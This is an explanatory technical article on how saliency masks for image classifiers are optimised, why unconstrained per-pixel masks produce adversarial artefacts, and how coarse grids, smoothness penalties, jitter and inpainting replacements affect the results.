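# Why saliency masks are upsampled and regularised, and what unconstrained per-pixel masks produce

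## What a saliency mask is and how it is found

A saliency mask is an array of numbers laid over an image that marks the parts a classifier's output depends on. The classifier takes a grid of pixel values and returns a score for each category it has learned to recognise. Most of the early work on masks used convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the image, and ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. ImageNet's 2013 competition set has 1.2 million training images in 1,000 classes.

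The scores come in two forms. The network first computes an unbounded class score S_c for each class c. The softmax function then turns these into probabilities that add up to 1:

P_c = exp(S_c) / Σ_j exp(S_j)

A class's probability can therefore rise because the scores of other classes fall, even when nothing new in the image favours the class itself. For this reason, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used raw scores when they generated images typical of a class. Later authors have used both raw scores and probabilities.

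Simonyan and his co-authors also posed the saliency question in the form still used, which is to rank an image's pixels by their influence on the score of a given class. The ranking can reveal that a classifier is right for a bad reason. If polar bears are the only class photographed in snow, a network can score perfectly on them by detecting snow. Fong and Vedaldi (2017) found a real case in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, using a photograph labelled "chocolate sauce" in ImageNet. Their mask highlighted the spoon, and hiding the spoon lowered the class probability more than hiding the jar of sauce.

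Simonyan and colleagues ranked pixels by the gradient, which is how fast the score changes as a pixel's value changes. Fong and Vedaldi objected that for a linear classifier, whose score is a weighted sum of the pixels, the gradient is just the list of weights. It is the same for every image, so it cannot show what mattered in a particular one. The alternative is to remove part of the image and measure how the score changes. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), Zeiler and Fergus did this by covering portions of the input. Fong and Vedaldi used an optimiser, which chooses what to cover by adjusting a mask.

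### The masked image

Write x for the original image, m for the mask and r for the replacement image, which is whatever appears where the mask takes the original away. The masked image is

m·x + (1 − m)·r

with the multiplication carried out pixel by pixel. A mask value of 1 keeps the pixel, a value of 0 replaces it, and a value in between blends the two. The formula has hardly changed since 2017: Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, give the same expression in their survey. An invented image of four grey pixels, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), shows it at work with mid-grey as the replacement.

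| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original x | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Replacement r | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Mask m | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Masked image | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.45 |

Suppose a linear classifier's score for some class is 4 times pixel 1, plus pixel 3, minus pixel 4. The original image scores 3.6 + 0.7 − 0.4 = 3.9. Greying out pixel 1 alone lowers the score by 1.6, pixel 3 alone by 0.2, and pixel 4 alone by 0.1. Greying out pixel 2 has no effect.

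These figures depend on using grey as the replacement colour. With black instead, removing pixel 4 *raises* the score by 0.4, so a pixel that counted slightly in favour of the class now counts against it, even though the classifier is unchanged. There is no neutral way to delete part of an image, because the network always receives a full grid of numbers. *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers* (Dabkowski and Gal, 2017) gives the example of a region painted green, which the classifier may process as grass, raising the probability of "giraffe".

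Researchers have tried many replacements for the removed pixels. Fong and Vedaldi used a constant colour, random noise and a blurred copy of the image. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020), which compares 26 explanation methods that work by removing parts of the input, also lists zeros, values extended from neighbouring pixels, and content filled in by a generative model. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) uses blurred context in some of the removed area and distracting content in the rest. Blur is popular because it keeps the image looking fairly natural, but a blurred mountain is still recognisably a mountain. Covert and colleagues argue that blurring does not fully remove a feature, since the blurred pixels still depend on the original ones.

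Blur also needs a correction of notation. In the formulas that Fong and Vedaldi printed for constant colour and noise, a mask value of 1 keeps the pixel. In their blur formula the width of the blur at pixel u is σ₀·m(u), so that 1 gives the strongest blur and 0 leaves the pixel alone. To agree with the other two, the width has to be

σ_max·(1 − m(u))

which is how Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, wrote it. (In 2017 the maximum was a standard deviation of 10.) This version varies the width of the blur from pixel to pixel, whereas Dabkowski and Gal blend the sharp image with one heavily blurred copy. The two agree where the mask is 1 or 0 and differ in between. Published pictures can confuse matters again: Fong and Vedaldi display their deletion masks subtracted from 1, so that the important region shows up bright.

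### Deletion and preservation

A mask that replaces the whole image will certainly lower the class score, and one that keeps everything will certainly preserve it, but neither shows where the evidence lies. Fong and Vedaldi therefore look for the *smallest* region whose replacement lowers the score or whose retention preserves it, and they pose the problem in two ways.

In the deletion task the aim is to make the score fall while removing as little as possible. With f_c for the classifier's output for class c, the mask is the one that minimises

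λ·Σ(1 − m) + f_c(masked image)

The sum runs over all pixels and measures how much the mask has removed. This is the area penalty, and λ is the price of each removed pixel. In the preservation task the aim is to keep the score high while retaining as little as possible, so the mask minimises

λ·Σm − f_c(masked image)

In the four-pixel example, deleting a pixel is worthwhile only if it lowers the score by more than λ. With grey as the replacement and λ = 0.5, the best mask deletes only pixel 1, which lowers the score by 1.6, while deleting any other pixel lowers it by less than 0.5. At λ = 0.15 the mask also deletes pixel 3, and at λ = 0.05 it deletes pixel 4 as well. The "smallest region" therefore depends on λ, and the choice of λ is partly arbitrary because it trades pixels against units of score. Fong and colleagues made this criticism of the 2017 formulation and proposed fixing the area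 in advance, then searching for the best mask of that size.

The two tasks pick out the same pixels for a linear classifier, but often not for a real network, because images contain redundant evidence. Dabkowski and Gal call the two answers the smallest destroying region and the smallest sufficient region, and illustrate them with a photograph of seals. The sufficient region is tiny. It shows only part of one seal's face and some whiskers, yet the classifier is still more than 90% confident. They remark that even a person would struggle to recognise what is left. The destroying region is much larger because it must remove the evidence for every seal. Dabkowski and Gal wanted a single mask that does both tasks well, so their objective rewards a high score inside the region and a low one outside it.

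### From on-or-off masks to gradient search

The natural mask is binary, meaning it either keeps or replaces each pixel. A mask over d positions has 2^d settings, and Covert and colleagues note that an exact solution requires examining all of them. For a 28 by 28 grid, that is about 10^236 masks. Testing one pixel at a time takes little computation but misses combinations, such as two eyes when either alone would be enough for the model's prediction.

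Nearly all mask methods let each mask value range over the whole interval from 0 to 1, so the masked image changes smoothly as the mask changes. If the classifier is differentiable, as neural networks are for practical purposes, calculus gives the direction in which to adjust every mask value at once. By the chain rule, the slope of the output with respect to one mask value is the slope with respect to that pixel of the masked image, multiplied by (x − r) at that pixel. For a colour image, the slope is the sum of these products over the three channels. A pixel that barely differs from its replacement has a slope near zero, because swapping it would barely change the image.

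Gradient descent repeats a small correction. In the deletion task each step changes a mask value by

−η·(slope − λ)

where η is the step size, and then clips the result to stay between 0 and 1. In the four-pixel example, start with every pixel kept, λ = 0.5 and η = 0.1. Pixel 1 has a slope of 1.6, so its mask value drops by 0.11 at each step and reaches 0 at the tenth. Pixel 3 has a slope of 0.2, below the price, so the correction pushes it upwards and the clipping holds it at 1.

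In a network, the slopes change as the mask changes, so the search recomputes them at each step. Fong and Vedaldi ran 300 steps for each image on GoogLeNet, a convolutional network from Google. They started from the smallest centred disc whose removal cut the class score by 99%, measured against a fully blurred image. The search is local, so it can settle on a mask that is not the best one. It is also slow, so Dabkowski and Gal trained a second network that produces a mask in a single pass and processes more than a hundred images per second.

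Relaxing the mask to allow values between 0 and 1 still produces a binary mask for a linear classifier, ties aside, but a network's mask can contain values such as 0.6, which don't clearly mean "kept" or "removed". The values often move towards 0 or 1 anyway, and *What Pixels Are Enough?* reports masks that typically become nearly binary during the search. A more serious problem is that the area penalty can treat very different masks as equal. On an image of 224 by 224 pixels, replacing about 1,000 pixels completely incurs the same penalty as mixing 2% of the replacement into every pixel. The first change leaves a visible hole, while the second, if the replacement is mid-grey, moves no pixel by more than 0.01 on the scale from 0 to 1, which a viewer would be unlikely to notice.

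### Adversarial examples and the number of unknowns

That expectation is wrong because neural networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples. These are inputs with a small, deliberately chosen change that makes a classifier give the wrong answer, often while the image looks the same to a person. Szegedy and colleagues introduced the term for neural networks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), after finding that an imperceptible but non-random change to a test image could alter a network's prediction arbitrarily. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) fooled GoogLeNet by shifting every input value by 0.007, up or down according to the sign of the gradient. That shift corresponds to the smallest bit of an 8-bit image. They explained that small changes add up across the inputs. If a classifier is almost linear, with n inputs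 and weights of average size a, shifting every input by ε in the worst direction moves the score by ε·a·n, which grows with n even though no single change exceeds ε. More recent networks are also vulnerable. *SmoothShift* (2026) describes attacks on large vision-language models, which take in both pictures and text, where the clean and altered images look alike but their internal representations grow further apart from layer to layer.

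A mask can change an image in fewer ways than the perturbations Goodfellow and colleagues used, because it can only move each pixel towards its replacement. But their argument depends on how many values can change independently, and that number varies widely between masks. For a 224 by 224 image, a mask with one free value per pixel has 50,176 unknowns, or 150,528 if each colour channel has its own value. Fong and Vedaldi's standard setting for GoogLeNet was a 28 by 28 grid, which has 784 unknowns and is enlarged eightfold in each direction to cover the image. Each unknown then controls roughly a block of 64 pixels, so the mask cannot produce a pattern that needs neighbouring pixels to change independently.

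Recent methods differ widely in how many parameters define the mask. *What Pixels Are Enough?* defines its mask at full image resolution. *Extremal Contours* (2025) describes the region by a smooth closed outline with 2K + 3 parameters, where K is the number of wave terms that shape the outline. An outline with ten terms therefore needs 23 parameters.

With enough free values, the search can find an adversarial mask, which changes the output through the pattern it imprints on the image rather than through the content it removes or keeps. Such a mask can solve the deletion task as written without helping to locate the evidence for the object. Researchers have responded in four ways. Fong and Vedaldi search over a coarse grid and penalise differences between neighbouring values. Fong and colleagues search only among masks that are smooth by construction. A third group thinks fine detail is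 worth keeping and looks for safeguards against adversarial masks that do not involve smoothing. A fourth accepts scattered pixels as the evidence the classifier uses, even if they make little sense to a person.

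## What the search produces when every pixel is free

Fong and Vedaldi published two adversarial masks that their deletion search found for GoogLeNet. The mask for a photograph of a cup has intricate swirls along the rim. In the other photograph, which includes a pole and some sky, the mask leaves the pole in place and puts sharp, unnatural marks in the sky. GoogLeNet recognised both photographs with high confidence before masking and failed on both afterwards, so the masks achieved the goal of the deletion task. But if we read them as explanations, the evidence would lie in a pattern that the cup doesn't have and in an empty patch of sky.

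The settings printed with the pictures show that both searches penalised differences between neighbouring mask values, so neither was completely unrestricted. For the pole, the weights on area and smoothness are Fong and Vedaldi's defaults, so a smoothness penalty of ordinary strength was not enough to prevent the marks in the sky.

Dabkowski and Gal multiplied a photograph of a tabby cat by a mask, which amounts to blending the photograph with a constant colour. The masked picture looks practically the same as the original, but the classifier no longer recognises a tabby cat. The mask gives no useful indication of where the cat is or which of its features mattered.

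*Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (2025) links this problem in masks to earlier experiments in which researchers optimised whole images. The resulting pictures resembled random noise, but classifiers labelled them confidently.

### Why tiny changes are enough

Goodfellow and colleagues' point that small changes add up also applies to masks. A rough calculation shows how much the search gains by selecting which pixels to remove. Take a 224 by 224 pixel image with one mask value per pixel, and start with every pixel kept. Suppose each pixel can move the score by the same amount, a, per unit of mask change, and that half the pixels raise the score when removed and the other half lower it. This is an idealisation, since real pixels differ widely.

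In the deletion task the search wants only the 25,088 pixels whose removal lowers the score. If it reduces each of their mask values by 0.02, the score falls by

25,088 × 0.02 × a ≈ 502a

Now choose 25,088 pixels at random and change them by the same 0.02. Helpful and harmful pixels mostly cancel. A sum of n random signs typically has a size of about √n, so the typical change is

√25,088 × 0.02 × a ≈ 3a

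Both masks are equally faint and incur the same area penalty, yet the chosen pixels have roughly 160 times the effect.

The search lowers the score so much because it selects pixels one at a time. Removing them faintly makes the result hard to see, but removing 502 helpful pixels completely would use the same area and, in this simple model, also lower the score by 502a. A solid patch of 502 pixels, about 22 on each side, contains whatever mix of helpful and harmful pixels falls inside it, so its typical effect is √502 × a, or about 22a.

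The calculation leaves out the case saliency methods are meant to find, in which removing many pixels from one patch, such as a cat's face, pushes the score in the same direction. Such a patch can change the score by far more than 22a. The calculation also ignores the correlation between the slopes of neighbouring pixels and the score's nonlinear response to larger changes. The figures therefore show how the effect scales with the number of free choices, but do not predict its size for any particular network. The search ends on the face or on scattered pixels, depending on which changes the score more for its area.

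The deletion task makes the scattered solution easier to reach because the search can succeed by raising the score of any of ImageNet's 999 other classes. In *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018) compared the two tasks on a ResNet, another convolutional network. They saw more artefacts in the deletion masks, especially when a flat average colour replaced the removed pixels, and suspected that the cause was the many ways to raise some other class's score. They based the comparison on example pictures, but it persuaded them to use the preservation task for the rest of their experiments.

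### Explaining a class that is not in the picture

When the image contains the object being explained, such as a cup or a cat, a reader has to judge whether the mask has missed real evidence. Wagner, Köhler and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, avoided that judgement by asking for an explanation of a class that was absent from the image. A sound method should return an empty mask, because the image contains no evidence for that class.

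Wagner and colleagues drew 1,000 photographs from ImageNet's validation set, using only those for which the network's predicted probability of the true class was at least 0.995. The target was the class with the lowest predicted probability. The search began with every mask value at 0, which made the network's input uniform grey, and then restored parts of the photograph to make the target more probable. To make failure as easy as possible, they dropped the penalty on how much the mask restores.

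Without a defence, the search made all four networks tested (AlexNet, VGG16, GoogLeNet and ResNet-50) predict the absent class for 100% of the images. With the gradient filter that Wagner and colleagues proposed, it succeeded for at most 0.2%. From a photograph of an agama, a kind of lizard, the search produced an image that VGG16 classified as a limousine with probability 1. The mask was so faint that the researchers amplified it sevenfold to make it visible in print.

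They repeated the test with a plain black image in place of the photographs, targeting each of 998 ImageNet classes in turn. The unprotected search again succeeded every time on all four networks. A black image contains no object for the mask to reveal, so the pattern must have come entirely from the mask.

Their masks had more freedom than an ordinary per-pixel mask because each colour channel had its own mask value. The search could remove the red from a pixel and leave the green and blue, which creates colours found in neither image. Because of this extra freedom and the missing area penalty, the 100% figure shows what a free mask can do but doesn't estimate how often an ordinary search goes wrong.

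The agama photograph also suggests a problem that would be harder to notice. When Wagner and colleagues asked for an explanation of "agama", the correct class, the unprotected search returned a much sparser mask than the protected one. They assumed the unprotected search had added new structures, which allowed it to use fewer pixels. A user who saw only the sparse mask might take it for a more precise explanation.

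### Whether the replacement image is at fault

All these masks blend the photograph with a replacement, and a poor choice of replacement could explain part of the failure. With a constant grey, the search can make marks wherever the photograph isn't grey, including in a clear blue sky. With a blurred copy of the photograph, it can barely change a clear sky, because the sky looks almost the same when blurred.

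Fong and Vedaldi's observations fit this account. They found that constant colours and noise led to artefacts more easily than blur did, because both allow sharp colour contrasts. The marks in the sky came from a constant colour. But they obtained the swirls on the cup by applying constant colour, noise and blur jointly, so requiring one mask to work with all three replacements did not rule out an adversarial solution.

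Blur also leaves much of the evidence in place. In *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, Agarwal and Nguyen (2019) blurred 2,000 photographs completely, at the strength Fong and Vedaldi had used, and the average confidence in the target class was still 0.32. Random guessing among ImageNet's classes would give 0.001. In a separate test, they cut the bird out of 1,000 bird photographs and filled the hole with blur, grey, noise or plausible background from a generative model. Inception-v3, a convolutional network that recognised 92.3% of the originals, still recognised 26.4% of the birds after blurring, 13.3% after greying out, 4.4% after noise and 8.9% after generative filling. In their summary, they describe both blurred and greyed-out objects as three times more recognisable than those removed by the generative model, but their figures give a ratio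 of about 3 for blur and 1.5 for grey.

Noise thus removed the birds most thoroughly, although Fong and Vedaldi found it to be one of the two replacements most likely to cause artefacts. A replacement that hides the original content well can still make it easy for the search to create adversarial patterns.

Wagner and colleagues looked for the replacement that would give the network as little information as possible. They measured this by the entropy of the network's output, which reaches its maximum, 6.91 for 1,000 classes, when the probability is spread evenly over all classes. Uniform grey scored 6.90 on AlexNet, 6.31 on VGG16, 5.09 on ResNet-50 and 4.08 on GoogLeNet, whereas photographs blurred at Fong and Vedaldi's strength scored between 3.22 and 4.83. Grey was the least informative replacement on every network except GoogLeNet, where noise was less informative. The absent-class test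 also used grey, and on AlexNet the search still succeeded every time, even though grey was almost completely uninformative there.

Another option is to vary the replacement during the search. Blending a pixel of brightness 0.5 with a replacement of 0.2 darkens it, while blending it with 0.8 lightens it, so a mask value that lowers the score in one case will tend to raise it in the other. A mask that has to work for many replacements cannot depend on a precise pattern of light and dark. When training their mask-producing network, Dabkowski and Gal replaced pixels with a blurred copy of the image half the time and with a random colour plus noise the rest of the time. They reported that the masks improved greatly, but they described the protection from random colour and noise as slight. They wrote that artefacts could still occur "even with all these measures", so they considered a smooth mask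 necessary as well. *Activation Matching for Explanation Generation* (2025) also combines the two methods, testing its masks against randomly perturbed backgrounds and penalising differences between neighbouring values.

### Filling the gap with plausible content

Replacing pixels with grey, noise or blur also produces images unlike those the classifier saw in training. *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) raises this objection to masking, occlusion and blurring in general. The unfamiliar images can mislead a method even when its mask is coarse. Agarwal and Nguyen examined LIME, which divides a photograph into patches of similar pixels and greys out random sets of patches. Across 100,000 of these greyed-out images, about 20.5% received one of three labels: "jigsaw puzzle", "maze" or "hen-of-the-wood", which is a mushroom. When a generative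 model filled the patches instead, the labels were spread almost evenly over the classes.

An inpainter is a generative model that learns to complete a picture from the parts that remain. Filling the masked pixels with one should make scattered masks less effective, because the neighbours of an isolated missing pixel usually reveal roughly what it was. The inpainter can then restore it, and the score hardly changes. A missing head is much harder to restore from a body and some background. Chang and colleagues found some evidence for this when they removed random pixels from 1,000 photographs. A ResNet's confidence in the correct class was higher after generative filling than after filling with an average colour, blur or noise.

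Their method, FIDO, gives each mask position a probability of being kept. At each step it draws a batch of nearly on-or-off masks from those probabilities, fills the gaps and adjusts the probabilities. Chang and colleagues ran it on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images with several replacements, and scored the results in two ways. Localisation error is the percentage of images for which a box around the mask fails to match the labelled object. The saliency metric, which Dabkowski and Gal introduced, crops the image to the smallest rectangle containing the marked region, enlarges the crop and shows it to the classifier. Its value is

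log(max(area, 0.05)) − log(probability)

where area is the crop's share of the image. Lower is better. The crop contains only original pixels, so an adversarial pattern in the mask cannot improve the classifier's response to it. The table gives these scores beside Agarwal and Nguyen's recognition rates for removed birds.

| Replacement | Birds still recognised (Inception-v3) | Saliency metric (ResNet) | Localisation error (ResNet) |
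|---|---|---|---|
| Constant colour | 13.3% | 0.836 | 53.1% |
| Noise (with a random colour in FIDO) | 4.4% | 0.728 | 50.8% |
| Blur | 26.4% | 0.766 | 51.6% |
| Generative inpainter | 8.9% | −0.021 | 57.0% |

The inpainter has by far the best saliency metric but the highest localisation error. A much cruder method, filling each gap with the average of nearby pixels, has the lowest localisation error of any replacement in FIDO, at 46.7%. Chang and colleagues did not expect their masks to match the labelled boxes closely, because the masks pick out small regions and sometimes useful context, such as the net around a fish. That explanation is reasonable, but it means we can't use the localisation figures to tell which replacement reveals more about the classifier.

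Every FIDO score in the table comes from a restricted mask. Even with the inpainter, Chang and colleagues searched over a 56 by 56 grid of values, enlarged it to full size and added a mild smoothness penalty. To see what the grid contributed, they switched off the smoothness penalty and tried several grid sizes on two example images. When they replaced pixels with an average colour, they needed a coarser grid to avoid artefacts. The inpainter produced far fewer artefacts, but small ones still appeared outside the objects. All the methods they compared, including FIDO with the inpainter, tended to produce artefacts when the area penalty was low.

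A further experiment tested the inpainter and the new search method separately. On 1,000 images, Fong and Vedaldi's method with blur had a saliency metric of 1.097. Keeping the blur but switching to FIDO's search improved it to 0.763. Keeping the old search but adding the inpainter gave values from 0.535 to 1.426, depending on the threshold used to decide which parts of the continuous mask counted as removed. The threshold with the best saliency metric had a localisation error of 79.1%, compared with 61.3% for the original method. Using FIDO's search and the inpainter together gave a saliency metric of −0.092. On this metric, the inpainter worked well only with FIDO's search, which does not allow intermediate mask values and so cannot mix a faint pattern into the whole image.

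Agarwal and Nguyen thought that Chang and colleagues had used the inpainter for the wrong task. In the preservation task, it must generate a whole background from a small piece of the object. When they tested this on 50 bird photographs, they got backgrounds containing feathers and beaks. They preferred deletion, where the inpainter replaces an object with content that matches its surroundings, which is closer to what it was built for. But Chang and colleagues had avoided deletion because it produced more artefacts.

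In preliminary trials, Agarwal and Nguyen found that adding an inpainter to Fong and Vedaldi's method did not improve it, though they gave no figures. They attributed this to the method's instability and the strong influence of its area and smoothness penalties. They instead used a simpler search that repeatedly removes the two cells with the largest gradients from a 28 by 28 grid until the class probability reaches chance level. This search has no smoothness penalty, but its grid is as coarse as Fong and Vedaldi's.

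On 2,000 ImageNet photographs classified by ResNet-50, localisation error was 29.35% for the original method, 24.4% for the simpler search with blur, and 24.03% for the simpler search with the inpainter. Nearly all of the improvement came from changing the search. The inpainter improved the deletion score more than the new search did. This score is the area under the curve of class probability as pixels are removed in order of importance, and lower is better. It fell from 0.1654 to 0.1530 with the new search, and to 0.1311 when the inpainter replaced blur. Agarwal and Nguyen also compared grids of 28, 56 and 112 cells on a side. The masks still changed with grid size when the inpainter was used, but less than they did with blur.

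The benefit is smaller still in *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Map Methods for Model Interpretability* (Phang, Park and Geras, 2020), which changed one component at a time in a network trained to produce masks for ResNet-50. With the classifier held fixed, localisation error on 50,000 held-out images was 36.1% with no infilling, 36.2% with blur, 39.4% with the inpainter that Chang and colleagues had used, and 39.6% with DFNet, a newer inpainter. DFNet did give a better saliency metric, at −0.03 compared with 0.08 for blur and 0.11 for the older inpainter. Phang and colleagues kept their penalties on area and smoothness throughout.

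These experiments give good reason to choose the replacement carefully. An inpainter makes scattered removals less effective, avoids the jigsaw-puzzle effect and usually improves the saliency metric. The case for removing the mask's constraints is much weaker, because every study kept at least one: Chang and colleagues used a grid and a smoothness penalty, Agarwal and Nguyen a grid, and Phang and colleagues a smoothness penalty. None of them measured how often a completely unconstrained mask goes wrong when an inpainter fills the removed pixels. The closest evidence is a pair of example images from Chang and colleagues, in which artefacts remained. The absent-class test would be a more direct check if run with an inpainter, but Wagner and colleagues left generative replacements out of their study because of the extra computation.

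Inpainters themselves may also need coarse masks. Phang and colleagues note that the released version of the inpainter Chang and colleagues used was trained only on rectangular holes. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) fills removed regions with the image generator Stable Diffusion. It first averages pixel importance over 16-pixel patches because the generator "struggles with distant single pixels". *Inpainting Insights* (2026) uses a different inpainter, LaMa, with LIME, but it still removes whole patches and adds a setting that enlarges the removed area.

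## The case for coarse masks: upsampling and smoothness penalties

Fong and Vedaldi responded to their adversarial masks by restricting the mask itself. They define an explanation as a rule that predicts how a classifier will respond to some set of inputs, so an explanation can be more or less accurate. A deletion mask is a prediction that the class score will fall if a particular region disappears. They had to define "disappears", and they wanted it to mean something that could plausibly happen to a photograph.

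Training a classifier on natural photographs does little to determine how it responds to other images. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2015), in *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images*, describe such networks as essentially "unspecified" outside the domain of their training images. Swirls along the rim of a cup fall outside that domain, and a network would almost never receive them in ordinary use. Fong and Vedaldi accept that these artefacts reveal something real about the network, but set them aside because they wanted to describe "the behavior of black boxes under normal operating conditions".

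"Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation" draws two conclusions about mask design. An explanation should generalise, so its effect shouldn't depend on the exact details of one mask. A mask should also have a simple, regular structure so that it cannot adapt to the network's quirks. Someone who wants to know everything that can change GoogLeNet's output has no reason to accept this argument.

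### The Meaningful Perturbation objective

Write m for the coarse mask, which has 28 by 28 values, M for the same mask enlarged to the size of the image, and τ for a small random shift. Fong and Vedaldi's full deletion objective, usually known by the "meaningful perturbation" of their title, is to minimise

λ₁·Σ(1 − m) + λ₂·Σ|∇m|^β + E_τ[f_c(x shifted by τ and masked with M)]

The first term is the area penalty. The second is total variation (TV), which sums the differences between each mask value and its neighbours after raising them to the power β. The third is the class probability averaged over random shifts, which is approximated by drawing new shifts during the search.

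| Part | Setting | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Coarse grid | 28 × 28 values, enlarged eightfold | Patterns that need neighbouring pixels to differ |
| Blur of the enlarged mask | Standard deviation of 5 pixels | Hard edges between grid cells |
| Total variation | λ₂ = 0.01, β = 3 | Scattered marks and abrupt edges |
| Random shift (jitter) | 0 to 3 pixels | Patterns that work only in exact alignment with the image |
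| Area penalty | λ₁ = 0.0001 | Removal of the whole image |
| Blurred replacement | Standard deviation of up to 10 pixels | Sharp colour contrasts |

The search ran for 300 steps using Adam, a form of gradient descent that adapts its step sizes, at a learning rate of 0.1. In *Supplementary Materials for "Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation"*, Fong and Vedaldi say they blurred the edge of the disc that the search started from so that it would not trigger artefacts, and then shrank the disc to the size of the grid.

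With the weights as printed, the smoothness penalty has the most influence on the mask's shape. Removing all 784 cells adds a penalty of 0.078, on a scale where the class probability runs from 0 to 1. A complete jump from "keep" to "replace" between two neighbouring cells adds 0.01, as much as removing 100 cells, so most of the penalty on a removed region with a sharp outline comes from the outline.

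### What upsampling changes

The estimate for per-pixel masks showed that a faint mask could lower the score by 502a, where a is the effect of one pixel. The same model shows what happens when pixels have to share a value. Divide the 224 by 224 image into 784 cells of 8 by 8 pixels and give each cell one mask value. If the helpful and harmful pixels are still randomly mixed, the 64 effects inside a cell mostly cancel, and their sum has an average size of about 6.4a. Roughly half the cells, 392 of them, lower the score when removed. Reducing the mask values of those cells by 0.02 lowers the score by

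392 × 0.02 × 6.4a ≈ 50a

The 392 cells contain 25,088 pixels, so the area penalty is the same as before, but the effect is ten times smaller.

A coarse mask can lower the score by more than 50a if it doesn't have to be faint. The cells differ in their effect, so the search can concentrate the mask's whole area on the eight cells that lower the score most. Removing those cells completely would lower it by roughly 170a, a third of the per-pixel mask's reduction. But eight solid blocks are easy to see, so a reader can at least notice that they lie in an empty sky.

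Sharing values within a cell doesn't reduce the mask's effect where the evidence is concentrated. If all 64 pixels in a cell on a cat's face push the score the same way, the cell has an effect of 64a, and removing eight such cells lowers the score by 512a whether or not their pixels can vary separately. The face would be about as effective as the scattered solution with free pixels, but it is three times as effective as the best set of misleading blocks with 8 by 8 cells. The exact ratios again depend on the assumption of random signs.

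Blurring the enlarged mask restricts it further. The finest pattern the grid can represent alternates from one cell to the next and repeats every 16 pixels. A Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of 5 pixels reduces the contrast of a smooth wave of that length to about 15% of its original value.

### What jitter changes

Jitter moves the photograph by a few pixels relative to the mask. Mahendran and Vedaldi credit the idea to Google's "inceptionism" project, which randomly shifted an image while optimising it and obtained sharper, more vivid pictures. In mask search, jitter instead discourages patterns that work only when each mask value lands on one particular pixel, because they fail after the shift.

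The random-sign model can be used to estimate the effect of jitter. With one mask value per pixel and 16 allowed shifts, from 0 to 3 pixels in each direction, each value applies to 16 different pixels. Their effects partly cancel, so the faint mask lowers the score by about 100a instead of 502a, assuming the network responds to the shifted photograph as it did to the original. Jitter matters much less for a coarser mask, such as one of 8 by 8 cells, because a cell that moves by up to 3 pixels still covers mostly the same part of the image.

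### What total variation changes

Upsampling limits how fine a mask's pattern can be, whereas the total variation (TV) penalty increases with each difference between neighbouring cells. On an 8 by 8 grid, a checkerboard and a mask that removes the left half both remove 32 cells, so they have the same area penalty. In the checkerboard, all 112 pairs of neighbouring cells differ, so the TV with squared differences is 112. In the half mask, only the 8 pairs across the dividing line differ, so the TV is 8.

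The exponent β determines how the penalty treats gradual changes. If the mask goes from 0 to 1 in k equal steps, each step is 1/k and the total cost is

k × (1/k)^β = k^(1 − β)

| Width of the edge, k | β = 1 | β = 2 | β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 pixel | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 pixels | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 4 pixels | 1 | 0.25 | 0.063 |
| 8 pixels | 1 | 0.125 | 0.016 |

When the exponent β is 1, a sharp edge and a gradual one receive the same penalty. Any higher exponent penalises blurred edges less than sharp ones. At Fong and Vedaldi's value of 3, an edge spread over four cells receives a sixteenth of the penalty for a sharp edge.

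The higher exponent comes from work on a different problem. In *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014) reconstructed photographs from a network's internal representation of them. With β = 1, the reconstructions contained isolated spikes, because ordinary TV penalises a change equally whether it is sharp or gradual, so changes can concentrate around a few points. Setting β to 2 removed the spikes but washed out the picture and weakened its edges. For a mask, the equivalent drawback is an uncertain boundary between what matters and what does not. When Fong and Vedaldi wanted sharper masks for locating objects, they lowered β from 3 to 2. They also raised the area penalty tenfold and suppressed the five most probable classes instead of one. The localisation error on about 50,000 ImageNet images fell from 46.0% to 43.2%, but the improvement can't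 be attributed to the exponent because all three settings changed at once.

A high exponent also makes the penalty almost ignore faint patterns, because cubing a small number makes it tiny. This consequence is more serious for adversarial masks. For example, reducing the values of a random half of the pixels in a 224 by 224 mask by 0.02 removes nearly the same area as a solid 22 by 22 block. The faint mask has about 50,000 pairs of neighbours that differ, and the block has 88.

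| | β = 1 | β = 2 | β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faint scattered mask | 999 | 20 | 0.4 |
| Solid block with sharp edges | 88 | 88 | 88 |

At β = 1, TV penalises the faint mask far more than the block. At β = 3, it penalises the block about 220 times as much as the faint mask. Softening the block's edges would narrow this gap, but only very wide edges would close it. On a full-resolution mask, TV with β = 3 therefore protects poorly against the faint patterns that make per-pixel masks misleading. The coarse grid has to provide that protection, while TV keeps the visible marks together. Both of Fong and Vedaldi's published adversarial masks came from searches with β = 3.

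### How well the restricted masks held up

Fong and Vedaldi tested whether their masks depended on fine detail. On 5,000 ImageNet images, they blurred each finished mask again, converted it to an on-or-off shape and replaced the part of the photograph it covered. This should have destroyed the effect of any mask that relied on a delicate pattern. GoogLeNet's score still fell quickly as the shape grew, whether the replacement was constant colour, noise or blur, the only one used in the search. This is good evidence that the coarse masks mark regions whose content matters. Fong and Vedaldi did not test unrestricted masks in the same way, so the result doesn't show how much the restrictions helped.

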